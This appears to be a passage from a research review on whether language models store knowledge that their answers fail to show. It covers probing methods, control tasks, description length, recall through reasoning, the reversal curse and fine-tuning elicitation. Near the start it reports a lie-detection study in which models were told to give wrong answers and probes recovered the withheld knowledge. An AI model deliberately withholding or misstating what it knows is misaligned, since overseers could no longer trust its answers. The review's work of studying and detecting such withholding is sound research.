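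This was a test of logic, so its numbers don't apply to stored facts. But it shows that a model can seem to know far less than its output probabilities indicate. A tester with access to those probabilities should check them before concluding that only a probe can detect the missing knowledge.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probes identified the right answer much less often when a model didn't know it than when it did. Dingeto instructed eight open models from five families to give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On questions that a model could answer when it tried, a probe identified the right option 70% to 87% of the time. On questions that the model couldn't answer, the probe was right only 28% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

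The probe could therefore detect knowledge that the models had been instructed to withhold, but it found few right answers that the models couldn't already give. Park and colleagues also found small differences on academic tests. However, Dingeto's probe detects one particular signal, and a different probe might have found more knowledge on the questions the models got wrong.

Evidence on larger models is thin, and no model in any of these studies has more than 32 billion weights. Park and colleagues report that KAPPA still helped a Qwen3 model of that size, so some gap remained. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hidden states can predict if a model will answer correctly, and included a 32-billion-weight model. It found a model's own states more informative than another model's only on factual questions where the two models differed. Probing requires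 access to hidden states, which companies that offer their models only through a website or a paid connection generally don't provide. Outside researchers therefore can't repeat these tests on the most capable systems, though the companies could.

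## Can a probe's score be trusted as a measure of knowledge?

Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, so a high score may come partly from what the probe learned from those examples. Even a score that comes from the model may reflect something other than knowledge of a fact, such as how familiar the subject is. Most studies that report a gap between what probes find and what models answer compare a trained probe with an untrained prompt, so they are poor evidence of what fine-tuning misses.

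### Memorised labels

A hidden state usually carries enough detail to identify the word it belongs to, so a flexible probe with enough examples can memorise a label for each word, even if the model never learned the property the labels describe. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained each probe on the real labels and another of the same design on a control task with random labels.

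The real task was to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories, using hidden states from ELMo, a language model from 2018. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary had one of the same 45 labels, chosen at random and kept wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

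| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score about equally well on the real task, but the largest can memorise random labels almost as well as it learns real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that when selectivity is this low, nobody can tell whether the probe used the property or some irrelevant feature.

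*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. Its prompt-based probe scored 74% on a control task, only 20 points below its score on the real task, although other tests had suggested that it was the most selective probe in the comparison. A hidden state that identifies the word also helps the probe predict random labels, so the control score partly reflects the model.

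Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a high score takes. Imagine two people who both have the hidden states, only one of whom has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both people train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits. The total is the description length:

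description length = cost of the first block without a probe + sum of −log₂ p over all later labels

Suppose there are 1,000 answers labelled right or wrong, in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block takes 1 bit per label to encode, or 100 bits. If the property is easy to read, a probe trained on those 100 labels might give every later label a probability of 0.9. Each later label then takes 0.15 bits, and the total is about 237 bits. If the property is hard to read, the probe might still be at chance in the second block (400 bits) and reach 0.9 only in the third (76 bits), for a total of 576 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second needs more than twice as many bits.

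At ELMo's lowest layer, a large probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). Description length, for which lower is better, was about 302,000 bits for the random labels and 173,000 for the real ones. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Eight were more accurate on the random labels, but none had a shorter description length for them.

### Patterns that carry over to new facts

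Probes for facts are less exposed to memorisation because researchers can test them on facts that were not in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues removed every training question that also appeared in the test set. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. A probe that had only memorised its labels would rank the test answers no better than chance. Their linear probe also did almost as well with 1,000 training questions as with 2,000, which suggests that the property it detects is easy to read. This evidence is indirect because they ran no control task and did not measure description length.

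Even when the training and test facts are separate, a probe can learn a general pattern. The training questions covered the same four relations as the test, and products often share a word with their maker, as the Chevrolet Impala does. For the Volvo B58 bus, the probe ranked "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" above BMW. It may have read a stored fact about the bus, or it may have learned from other products to prefer answers that repeat part of the question. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that contained the whole answer, but this question contained only half of it. Spouses often share a surname, so the same pattern could help with questions about them. It should be much less useful for authors and record labels, and the probe beat the other methods on those too.

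Villuri and colleagues found that visible clues in the text could account for everything one probe achieved. They asked small models to write conclusions from a set of premises and trained probes to predict which conclusions were correct. For a model with 4 billion weights, a classifier that used only ten features of the text, such as its length and format, ranked correct conclusions above incorrect ones 95% of the time. The probe did so 82% of the time, and combining the two was no better than using the classifier alone. The models' incorrect conclusions were mostly fragments, which are easy to spot. Short names can contain fewer such clues than whole sentences.

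Removing the question from the probe's input can show how much the probe relies on the answer alone. In a separate test, where models judged whether a given conclusion was valid, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises. The probe's success at ranking fell from 96% to 82%, so much of that success came from detecting conclusions that sounded implausible. When the wrong conclusions only swapped the roles of two things in the right one, it fell from 92% to 59%, so the probe did depend on the premises in those cases. A similar test would be easy to run on facts, by giving the probe "Volvo Buses" and "BMW" without mentioning the bus.

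A probe that detects truth in general should also work on new kinds of question. The evidence that probes do this is mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks had little in common and did not transfer reliably to other tasks, even when several were combined. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested 16 open models and found that common probing methods sometimes did worse than asking the model directly. But in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU exam questions than probes trained on MMLU itself.

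The choice of training examples may explain part of the disagreement. Until we know which examples produce a probe that transfers, testers should trust a probe only on the kinds of question it has been tested on. A probe that transfers poorly may have learned a narrower signal than truth, so its failure doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

### Familiarity with the subject

A probe can predict which answers are right just by detecting whether the subject is familiar, because models make fewer mistakes about familiar subjects.

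Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right, all about familiar subjects, and 50 wrong, all about unfamiliar ones. A probe that detects only familiarity would separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly. But it would give a right and a wrong answer to the same question equal scores, because the subject is equally familiar in both cases. This is why Gekhman and colleagues compare answers to the same question. Their measure counts a tie as a failure, so this probe would score zero.

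*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows that familiarity is a problem for probes that judge one answer at a time. A model that knows nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston may invent a birthplace, such as Portland. It may also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because his name and the city often appear together. To separate these two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. A large change meant that the answer depended on an association with the name. In Llama-3-8B, 1,406 of 8,787 errors depended on such an association.

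The best probe ranked right answers above the other errors, such as Portland, 93% of the time, but above errors of association only 69% of the time. Ranking answers by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page each month, which requires no access to the model, gave 87% and 48% respectively. Much of what the probe detected could therefore have been the subject's popularity.

Gekhman and colleagues sampled the wrong answers on their lists from the model, so those answers also include errors of association. A probe that measured only the strength of an association would often rank "BMW" first for the Volvo B58. Familiarity is therefore a poor explanation for their results, although it could explain many earlier claims that models know when they are wrong.

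Ashuach and colleagues explain why one model's hidden states usually predict another model's right answers about as well as that other model's own hidden states do. The models agreed on which factual questions they got right about 80% of the time, so most of the signal reflected how hard a question was for any model. On factual questions where the models disagreed, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5%. This advantage is better evidence of something specific to what each model has stored.

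Models seem to represent unfamiliarity in a form that training can use. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to decline 1,000 questions it had got wrong without relying on an association. It then declined 82% of new questions of this kind, but only 28% of questions where an association had misled it. It also declined 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly before the fine-tuning.

Probes may rely on different signals for known and unknown facts. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that the signal comes mainly from the link between question and answer when a model knows the relevant facts, and from patterns in the model's own answer when it doesn't. Success on facts that a model plainly knows is therefore only weak evidence that the probe will work on facts the model seems not to know, which matter most for hidden knowledge.

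### Information that is readable but unused

A probe can find information that a model never learned to use. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above its word layer with random ones, and a probe still identified parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained model. The random layers had preserved details about each word, and the probe learned to infer parts of speech from them.

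To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers change its hidden states and check whether the output changes. If removing the information changes the answer, the model was relying on it. Adding information can also change the answer, but this shows only that the model can respond to it, and the model may not normally do so. Park and colleagues pushed hidden states towards the option the probe selected, so their method provides evidence only that models can respond to the added information.

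Working on one group of layers at a time, Cheang and colleagues corrupted the hidden states for the subject's name, blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the name, and corrupted the hidden states at the end of the prompt. All three interventions strongly affected both right answers and errors of association, and had much less effect on the other errors. The attention result was bound to follow this pattern, because they had used attention to sort the errors. The model apparently uses what it has stored about Obama to produce both the right answer, Honolulu, and the wrong one, Chicago. Evidence that a model uses information about a subject is therefore not enough to show that it can tell true from false.

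*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) combines interventions with control tasks. It trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the study trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in its main results beat their controls.

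An intervention that has no effect doesn't refute hidden knowledge, because the claim is that the model fails to use what it has encoded. For capability testing, it matters more whether anyone could use that information. Gekhman and colleagues used it by having the probe choose among sampled answers, though accuracy rose by only 2.5 points.

### The missing fine-tuned baseline

Gekhman and colleagues compared their trained probe with methods that used a fixed instruction and no examples. They note that they did not optimise the instruction for producing answers and that a better one might have helped considerably. They also report no results, even in the appendices, for a model fine-tuned on the probe's 2,000 training questions. The 40% gap they found is therefore between a probe trained on those questions and methods that were not.

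A linear probe is a very limited form of fine-tuning, since it freezes the model and trains a new output on top of one layer. The gap between the probe's score and the prompt's may therefore show what a little training can bring out, which is almost the opposite of what fine-tuning misses. Suppose the average K, the share of pairs ranked correctly, is 0.60 for the prompt and 0.80 for the probe. A fine-tuned model that scored 0.75 would fall short of the probe by 0.05, while the prompt falls short by 0.20. A fine-tuned model that scored 0.85 would not fall short of the probe. The fine-tuned score could also be below 0.60 if fine-tuning damaged recall.

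A fair comparison would need two fine-tuned models. One would learn to judge answers as correct or incorrect, as the probe does. The other would learn to answer the questions, which is how developers usually test knowledge. Both would then score the same list of answers as the probe.

Even without fine-tuning, small adjustments to how a model answers can close much of the gap between its answers and a probe's score. Villuri and colleagues corrected their smallest model's bias towards "yes" without any labelled examples, using only the fact that half the conclusions were valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt was equally effective, mostly because it shifted the model's threshold for saying "yes". The base model had the same bias, so post-training hadn't created it.

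A bad threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K depends only on the order of the scores, but the wording of the prompt might explain some of it. For P(True), their best external method, they asked the model to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. Villuri and colleagues found that arbitrary letters can reverse a model's judgements. In one arrangement, where "B" meant that the conclusion followed, a 4-billion-weight model scored valid conclusions lower than invalid ones 97% of the time. Gekhman and colleagues used the letters in the more natural order, but asking for "yes" or "no" might still have narrowed the gap.

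Ye and colleagues used the same two letters when they asked OLMo models to check their own answers. This may partly explain why the smallest model did worse than chance.

### Percentages on different scales

Some reported gaps between a probe and a model come from subtracting scores that measure different things. Suppose a probe ranks the right answer above a single wrong one 84% of the time, while the model picks the right answer from four options 54% of the time. The apparent gap is 30 points. But to answer a four-option question correctly, the probe must rank the right answer above three wrong ones. If the three comparisons were independent, it would succeed 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 = 59% of the time, and the gap would be 5 points. Without independence, the probe's accuracy could be anywhere from 52% to 84%. Measuring the actual gap requires testing the probe on the same four-option questions.

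The average behind Ye and colleagues' headline 84% ignores the scores of wrong answers, and it can even be higher where the model knows less. In their largest model, it was 72% for common subjects and 84% for rare ones, although both the model's own answers and the four-option probe were more accurate on common subjects.

### Which results hold up

Gekhman and colleagues found the most convincing of the large gaps. Memorised labels, familiarity and mismatched scales can't explain it, though similar names may account for part of it. The gap is good evidence that three models of modest size encode facts that a fixed prompt does not bring out, but it can't show how many of those facts fine-tuning would miss.

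The problem of scales invalidates Ye and colleagues' headline gap of 30 points, but not the 22-point lead of their four-option probe or their finding that probes help more with rare subjects than with common ones. However, part of the 22-point lead must come from patterns rather than stored facts.

Park and colleagues found a gap of about 20 points on common misconceptions, measured on a single scale, and their interventions changed the models' choices. The main weakness of this result is still that the probe may have learned patterns in the answer key.

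Results are harder to dismiss when a probe finds almost nothing extra, because memorised labels, visible clues and additional training can all raise a probe's score. Even with these possible advantages, Park and colleagues' probes had almost no lead on most of the academic exam questions, so there is probably little more on those questions for a linear probe to find. A more flexible probe might find more, but it would need a control task to show that the extra accuracy came from the model.

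## How much can better questions and longer reasoning recover?

Probing requires access to a model's hidden states, but anyone who can use a model can reword a question or let the model reason before it answers. Outside researchers can therefore use these methods to test commercial models that they cannot probe. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, the strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they had to answer without reasoning first. When models trained to reason did so before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had otherwise missed.

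### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues took their facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the facts, wrote the questions and used web search to find questions with more than one right answer. The researchers dropped a fact if any of its questions failed a check, which left 2,150 facts with ten questions each. Two of the ten questions include the source article. Four are ordinary questions without the article, two direct and two reversed, and the other four are multiple-choice versions of those. One direct and one reversed question are worded like the article, and the other two ordinary questions are worded more casually.

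Calderon and colleagues asked 13 models from Google and OpenAI these questions, with and without reasoning. They say a model "encodes" a fact if it passes at least one of the two questions with the article, and "knows" it only if it passes all four ordinary questions.

Requiring a model to pass at least one question in one set but every question in another can create a gap by itself. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing each question, with or without context, and the results are independent. It would pass at least one of two questions 96% of the time and all four of the others only 41% of the time. The gap would be 55 points, even though the context made no difference.

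Real results are not independent, but the definitions still greatly affect the size of the gap. GPT-5 encoded 95.3% of the facts and knew 61.6% without reasoning, a gap of about 34 points. It passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, or 79% of all the facts. If knowing a fact required passing only the direct questions, the gap would be about 16 points, so the reversed questions account for roughly half of the 34-point gap.

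### Storage and recall in 13 models

The table shows the results for six of the models, as percentages of all the facts.

| Model | Encodes | Recalls at once | Recalls only after reasoning | Encodes but doesn't recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
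| Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Reasoning recovered 64% of GPT-5's recall failures and 58% of Gemini 3 Pro's, but only about a third of GPT-4.1's and a fifth of the largest Gemma model's. Developers had trained GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro to reason before answering, while the other two reasoned only because they were prompted to. For most of the Gemma models, prompting them to reason raised the chance that at least one of eight answers was right but lowered the chance that nearly all of them were. Models may therefore need training in reasoning before it reliably improves their recall, although these models also differ in many other ways.

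Even models trained to reason don't make full use of reasoning when recalling facts. Ma and Hewitt found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions. The same words didn't help with maths, presumably because the model already reasons step by step there without being told to.

Calderon and colleagues' figures suggest that larger models recall a greater share of the facts they store. Without reasoning, the smallest Gemma model recalled about 6% of the facts it encoded, and the largest recalled 47%. The researchers nevertheless conclude that larger models store more but don't necessarily recall better. Recall failures rose as a share of all facts because the larger model had many more stored facts to fail on.

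The encoding figures also apply only to fairly prominent facts, since most developers probably train on Wikipedia. They are not evidence that a model has stored 95% of the contents of a specialist chemistry journal.

Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, from the least visited fifth of Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning added 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, which narrowed the gap from about 21 points to about 12. In small models such as the 4-billion-weight Gemma, rare facts were also much less likely than popular ones to be encoded.

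Casual wording made no significant difference to the pass rate in any of the models. The test compared only overall rates, so a model could pass different facts with each wording and still have the same total. The result may therefore be consistent with the large effects of wording on BERT.

### The reversal curse

A model can fail completely when a question reverses the order of its training text. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. When the training sentences put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time. When they put the name first, it did so 0% of the time. The right name was no more probable than a random one, so sampling more answers would not have helped.

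This is probably because training on a sentence that begins with a name teaches the model to produce the description after the name, but not the name after the description. A model can easily reverse the sentence when it is in the prompt, so the problem is in learning from training text.

Something similar happens with real people. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When given a parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when asked about her. Articles about celebrities often mention their parents, but few articles are about the parents.

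The effect is much smaller in the Wikipedia tests, perhaps because other pages state many of these facts in the opposite order. GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and the reversed questions for 74%. Reasoning reduced the difference from 9 points to 2.

A model may be able to answer reversed multiple-choice questions by working forwards from the options, as in the Oasis example, so success on them doesn't show that it stores a fact in both directions. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* found evidence that models do this. It fine-tuned chat models on facts about the same kind of invented people and tested them with and without options. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave the right name for a description.

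| Order in the training text | No options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description, then name | 86.1% | 31.4% |

When the training text put the name before the description, the model could hardly ever produce the name from the description but usually recognised it in a list. When the description came first, the model usually produced the name but did little better than guessing at picking it from a list. When the researchers asked similar models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the fact usually began with one of the listed names. The models apparently went through the list and recalled what they had learned about each name, which works only if the name came before the description in training.

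The second row of the table also shows that testers can be wrong to treat multiple choice as the easier format, since an open question revealed knowledge that the multiple-choice question did not.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied the internals of models that had overcome the reversal curse. One of their methods blanks out part of a sentence and trains the model to restore it from the rest. This raised a small Gemma model's accuracy on reversed celebrity facts from near zero to 45%. When the training never required the model to restore the answer to the reversed question, accuracy was 0%.

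Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the hidden states for a fact and its reverse in models trained this way. The two were far apart, and in one type of model a linear probe could not tell a pair made up of a fact and its reverse from a pair of unrelated facts. This suggests that the models stored the two directions separately. However, the probe would have missed a more complicated connection, and large commercial models may store facts differently.

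If a model stores the two directions of a fact separately, some of the failures in the Wikipedia tests are failures of storage rather than recall. A model that has stored only the link from Oasis to the Boardwalk has no reverse link to recall when asked about the Boardwalk. A correct answer after reasoning doesn't show that the reverse link was stored, because the model could list Manchester bands and check each one using the forward link.

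### Why reasoning helps with a single fact

Reasoning has an obvious use in maths, where each step depends on the one before, but it is less clear why it should help with a question such as who wrote a book. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three models whose reasoning could be switched on and off without changing the weights. The experiments used 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 on the four relations, including authors and spouses, from the earlier *Inside-Out* experiments.

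With reasoning on, the models were more likely to produce at least one right answer, whether they had one attempt or 100. In some cases reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions with a right answer. The advantage often grew with more attempts, whereas the reinforcement learning described earlier hardly changed the result when models had hundreds of attempts. So reasoning seems to help models find some answers that they rarely find by repeated sampling without it. It helped no more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones, though the test had too few multi-step questions to compare the two precisely.

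Reasoning may help because it gives the model more computation. Every extra token passes through all the layers, and later tokens can draw on the results. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on the SimpleQA questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the others. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so switching to reasoning mode can't explain the whole improvement.

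Full reasoning scored about 28% and 57% on nearly the same questions. With one attempt per question, meaningless filler therefore provides most of the benefit. But filler never matched full reasoning over the whole range of attempts, and more filler was not always better. On SimpleQA, results improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then got worse.

The content of the reasoning also matters. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model mentioned while reasoning and removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They then switched reasoning off and put the remaining facts in the prompt. This recovered most of the improvement that reasoning had brought in the chance of at least one right answer, and did much better than filler of the same length.

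Gemini 2.5 Flash could not name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. When it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. It also answered correctly without reasoning when the prompt listed the first nine kings. When filler text replaced those names, it wrongly answered with the seventh king. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming, because recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall.

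Some facts on these lists mentioned the answer without linking it to the question, which could have helped the model guess. Removing every fact that mentioned the answer made the lists less helpful, but they still clearly helped more than the filler, so leaked answers don't explain the whole effect.

Priming can also lead a model to wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the other questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. But when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, reasoning with false facts still led to fewer right answers.

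This is weaker evidence of harm than inserting false facts into the reasoning would provide, because a model might have recalled less on some attempts and gotten both the intermediate facts and the final answer wrong for that reason. Either way, a tester who can check the intermediate facts and keeps only the attempts where they are true would raise expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the other questions.

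These results are a reason for testers who fine-tune to include reasoning in their training examples. Examples that put the answer straight after the question train the model to skip the step that helps it recall. This may partly explain why GPT-OSS-20B did so much worse on TriviaQA after Ma and Hewitt fine-tuned it on bare answers.

### Training a model to supply its own cues

If related facts help, a model might learn to produce better ones. In *From Storage to Access* (August 2026), Ying, Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to write short linking facts before a question is answered. If the question is where the band that recorded "Wonderwall" played its first gig, a useful linking fact would be that Oasis recorded the song.

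An unchanged copy of the original model then answered the question using these facts, and the first model got a reward if the answer was right. Because the answering model never changed, any improvement had to come from what the first model wrote. Both models also saw up to ten facts from relevant documents, but Ying and colleagues removed any that contained the answer.

On three sets of questions that require combining facts, average accuracy rose from 24.4% to 31.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 26.4% to 33.2% for Qwen3-8B. The gain doesn't come entirely from the documents. When Ying and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B without documents on one of the sets, accuracy was 24.2% with linking facts written by the untrained model and 30.0% with linking facts written by the trained one.

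It is harder to show that the linking facts came from pretraining. Another language model judged that more than 80% of them could not be inferred from the documents. But the trained model could also have invented those facts or learned them from the roughly 14,000 training questions. Ying and colleagues also blanked out the last part of correct linking facts and asked several models to fill it in. The trained model, which has 7 billion weights, filled it in correctly 35.2% of the time. The untrained models, including one with 72 billion weights, did so at most 27% of the time. The comparison favoured the trained model because it had written the facts itself.

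A further stage trained the model to reason and answer by itself. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 28.7% to 33.2% on Natural Questions and from 51.6% to 59.5% on TriviaQA after training on one set of multi-step questions. RECITE, a much simpler method that prompts the model to recite relevant information before answering, scored 34.8% and 57.4% without any training. Testers should probably try such a prompt before using reinforcement learning.

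### Recall or a good guess?

Calderon and colleagues propose that hidden knowledge, the facts that a probe can detect but the model doesn't express, may be ordinary stored facts that the model recalls only in the right context. If so, testers without access to hidden states could still find them by changing the prompt. These results make the proposal plausible, but none of the studies tried both probing and changing the prompt on the same facts. A good test would be to take the *Inside-Out* questions for which 1,000 samples never produced the probe's top-ranked answer and ask them again with the original article in the prompt.

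Even a right answer in that test might not come from recall, because the article could contain clues. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) examined this problem in BERT. Adding a relevant passage raised BERT's accuracy on the cloze test from 30.4% to 41.4%, with most of the improvement on questions where the passage contained the answer. When the answer was blanked out of the passage, accuracy was still 35.7%, but the improvement came from cases where BERT could work out the missing word from the rest of the passage.

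Cao and colleagues also cast doubt on the improvements that Jiang and colleagues got by rewording prompts. For questions about where someone worked, changing "used to work in" to "was born in" raised accuracy from 11% to 40%. The new prompt is about birthplaces, so it can hardly be better at retrieving where someone worked. It probably made BERT favour cities that were common in the answer key. On a new test in which every answer was equally common, accuracy with the original hand-written prompts fell from 30.4% to 16.5%.

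Calderon and colleagues took precautions against guessing. The answer never appears in the text before the gap, and they instructed the model that chose the facts to reject obvious ones, such as the country that Johannesburg is in. The precautions are not perfect, because the same instructions list "banana plants" as an excellent choice for the gap in "Panama disease infects ...", and a model might guess this answer from what grows in Panama.

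The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14.3% of the facts by this test, so the articles can't have made most answers obvious. But a stronger model can infer more from the same clues, and the 95% to 98% figures come from the strongest models. Calderon and colleagues could measure this effect by repeating the test with facts about events after a model's training cutoff. The model could not have stored those facts, so its score would show how often the context alone is enough.

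## Does fine-tuning reveal a capability or teach it?

Fine-tuning can also teach a model the ability it was meant to reveal, and the score may then overstate what the model could already do. This distinction matters for judging risk. If a model already has a dangerous ability, someone with a handful of examples and a little computing time may be able to bring it out. If the model lacks the ability, that person first needs the data to teach it.

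Accuracy can't show whether fine-tuning revealed a capability or taught it. Suppose a test asks which of four price bands a parcel belongs to, without naming the postal service. Two models both guess and get 25% right. After fine-tuning on the same 100 examples, both get about 87% right. The first had memorised the price tables of four postal services in pretraining and only needed to find out which one the test used. The second had never seen a price table and worked out the rules from the examples. Sun and Dredze's OLMo model, which could do MNLI only after fine-tuning, could have been like either of them.

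### Counting the bits a model absorbs

The two models differ in how much they had to learn from the examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure this. It builds on the description length that Voita and Titov used for probes, in which a label costs −log₂ p bits if the model gave it a probability of p. Excess description length takes four steps to calculate:

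1. Before the model trains on an example, record its loss on that example, which is the cost of the right answer in bits.
2. Train on the example, then do the same with the next one, until the model has seen every example once.
3. Finish the training, which may include more passes over the same examples, and measure the final model's average loss on new test questions.
4. Subtract this final loss from each recorded loss and add up the differences.

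For n examples, this comes to

excess description length = (sum of the n recorded losses) − n × (final test loss)

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the answers while the model was still learning. The second is the number of bits the finished model would need to encode the same number of new answers. The difference is the information the model gained from the examples and can use on new questions.

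In the parcel test, a blind guess among four bands has a loss of 2 bits. Both models end with a loss of 0.2 bits, which means they give the right band a probability of about 87%. The first model's loss is 2 bits on the first example, because its four price tables give different bands for that parcel. That example identifies the right table, so the loss is 0.2 bits on each of the other 99. The second model's loss falls evenly from 2 bits to 0.2.

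| | Already knew the tables | Learned the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the first example | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Loss on the last example | 0.2 bits | 0.2 bits |
| Sum of all 100 losses | 21.8 bits | 110 bits |
| 100 × final test loss | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| **Excess description length** | **1.8 bits** | **90 bits** |

The second model absorbed 50 times as much information to reach the same score.

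Subtracting the final loss removes the bits the model would still need to encode the labels after training, so the measure doesn't count them as learning. If the price bands in the examples were random, encoding 100 of them would take 200 bits and encoding the next 100 would take another 200, so the excess would be zero.

Isolated facts behave much like random labels, because learning where one invented person works doesn't help a model predict where the next one works. A total near zero can therefore mean either that the model had already learned the answers or that it had learned none of them and could not infer them from the examples. The test score distinguishes these cases, because only a model that had already learned the answers gets the new questions right.

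The total also depends on how the tester trains the model. Training usually processes examples in batches and updates the weights once per batch. With batches of 32, the first model in the parcel test would have a loss of 2 bits on every example in the first batch, and its total would be 57.6 bits instead of 1.8. A very low learning rate, which makes each update smaller, can also inflate the total. Donoway and colleagues therefore advise keeping the training method fixed when comparing models or tasks.

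### Larger datasets and the problem of format

A model that has only begun to learn can also have a small total, so Donoway and colleagues look at how the total per example changes as the dataset grows. For a latent ability, it falls from the start because the first few examples account for nearly all of the total. For a new skill with many parts, it rises at first, because a model that has seen only a few of the parts still fails most test questions, and so little of what it has learned carries over to them.

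They work this out for a simplified learner that masters each part of a skill after one example of it. If the skill has K equally common parts, and mastering a part saves Δ bits on each question about it, the expected total after n examples is approximately

KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)]

The table applies this to an invented skill with 50 parts, each worth 1.8 bits, and compares it with the model that already knew the price tables.

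| Training examples | Latent ability, bits per example | New skill, bits per example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.036 | 0.48 |
| 90 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.18 |

With ten examples, the two models' totals are almost equal, but the model with the latent ability has improved by 1.8 bits per test question and the other by only about 0.3. A low total is a sign of a latent ability only if it comes with a large improvement.

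The total also includes the bits a model needs to learn the format of the answers. Suppose every answer in the parcel test has to begin with "The answer is", and these words add 6 bits to a model's total in the first example and nothing after that. The first model's total rises from 1.8 bits to 7.8, and 6 of those bits have nothing to do with parcels. A model that learned only the three words would have a total of 6 bits, all from the first example, so its total per example would fall as the dataset grew, just as it does for a latent ability.

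Donoway and colleagues suggest counting only the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand with instructions or worked examples. Both should help, but neither removes the problem completely. For example, a model may have to learn to give a short name instead of an explanation, which changes the probability of the answer itself.

### Experiments where the starting point was known

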